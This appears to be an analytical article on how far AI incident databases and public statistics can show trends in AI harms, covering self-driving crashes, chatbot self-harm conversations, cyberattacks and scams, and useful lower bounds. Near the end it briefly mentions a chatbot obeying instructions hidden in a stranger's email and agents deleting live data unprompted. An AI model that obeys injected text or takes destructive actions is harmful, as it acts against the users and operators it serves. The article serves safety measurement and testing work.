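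For attacks, even a good count of conversations is only a rough guide to exposure. The number of passengers asking about flights could triple without the number of thieves tripling. The relevant measure is the number of attempted thefts, including failed ones, and attackers don't disclose their attempts. An airline could count the attempts it blocked, but that number would also rise if detection improved.

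### What happened when researchers tried it

Mengesha and colleagues work through five questions. They reach a trajectory for two of them and abstain on the other three.

Self-driving vehicles provide the best data. US manufacturers and operators have to report certain crashes to a federal regulator, which recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by roughly 40%, and the framework gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The distance for 2025 is partly extrapolated from figures published by one company, Waymo, and the regulator warns that it may receive several reports about the same crash. These errors would have to be large to reverse the result.

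The result for chatbots and self-harm is also "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, but it is much weaker than it looks. Relevant conversations rose from an estimated 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by the share of bad responses they had estimated from OpenAI's own tests, so the fall in harm per conversation, from 60% to 33%, mostly repeats the improvement that OpenAI reported. Those tests used especially difficult conversations, and the calculation also applies their results to other companies' chatbots. The incident databases had almost no influence on the verdict because they contained a handful of cases, while the estimates were in the millions.

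The researchers abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies, the topic closest to security incidents. In Verizon's annual data, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Neither trend is reliable evidence of how the problem changed, because the size of the organisation was unknown for about 70% of the breaches and the organisations that contribute data change from year to year. The researchers also had no figure for attempted attacks, and no source showed how many breaches involved AI, so they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers use it.

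Abstaining was right. A government that receives breach reports directly might answer the question, and the researchers suggest asking cybersecurity experts to supplement the public data. The other two abstentions, on wrongful arrests after facial recognition and on deepfake investment scams, had similar causes. For the scams, according to an old survey estimate, only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation.

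### Using incomplete data anyway

A count can still establish a minimum. Even if AIR's collection is incomplete, its records are enough to refute a claim that AI agents have never harmed anyone outside a laboratory. Mengesha and colleagues use databases this way in their framework, so if a database documents 20 disclosures, the estimate can't be lower than 20. They argue that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for most kinds of harm, but removing the duplicates first is safer, since 77 entries in the OECD's monitor turned out to cover only three cases. A rising minimum doesn't prove that the true total is rising.

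Engineers looking for precedents don't need a denominator. Before an airline lets its chatbot issue refunds, its security team could search for incidents in which a system that took instructions from the public could also spend money. Two well-documented cases might be enough to justify a spending limit. It would not matter much whether such incidents made up 2% or 20% of the database, or whether the database contained one in ten of them or one in a hundred.

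Classified incidents can also reveal gaps in test coverage. A single credible record of an agent deleting live data with no attacker involved is a good reason to test for that, and the comparison of AIR with InjecAgent found a class of such failures that the InjecAgent benchmark leaves out. The counts can't show how many tests each type of failure deserves, because rare failures may be the most damaging and common ones may just be those that researchers like to publish.

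Aviation has worked with the same limitation for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA combines several reports about one event in its voluntary reporting system, and that NASA warns against using the data to estimate how often such events happen or to establish a stable trend. Pilots and engineers can still learn from an individual report about a confusing instrument. Similarly, people can learn from a report about a chatbot that followed instructions in a stranger's email, as long as the report describes what the chatbot could read and do.
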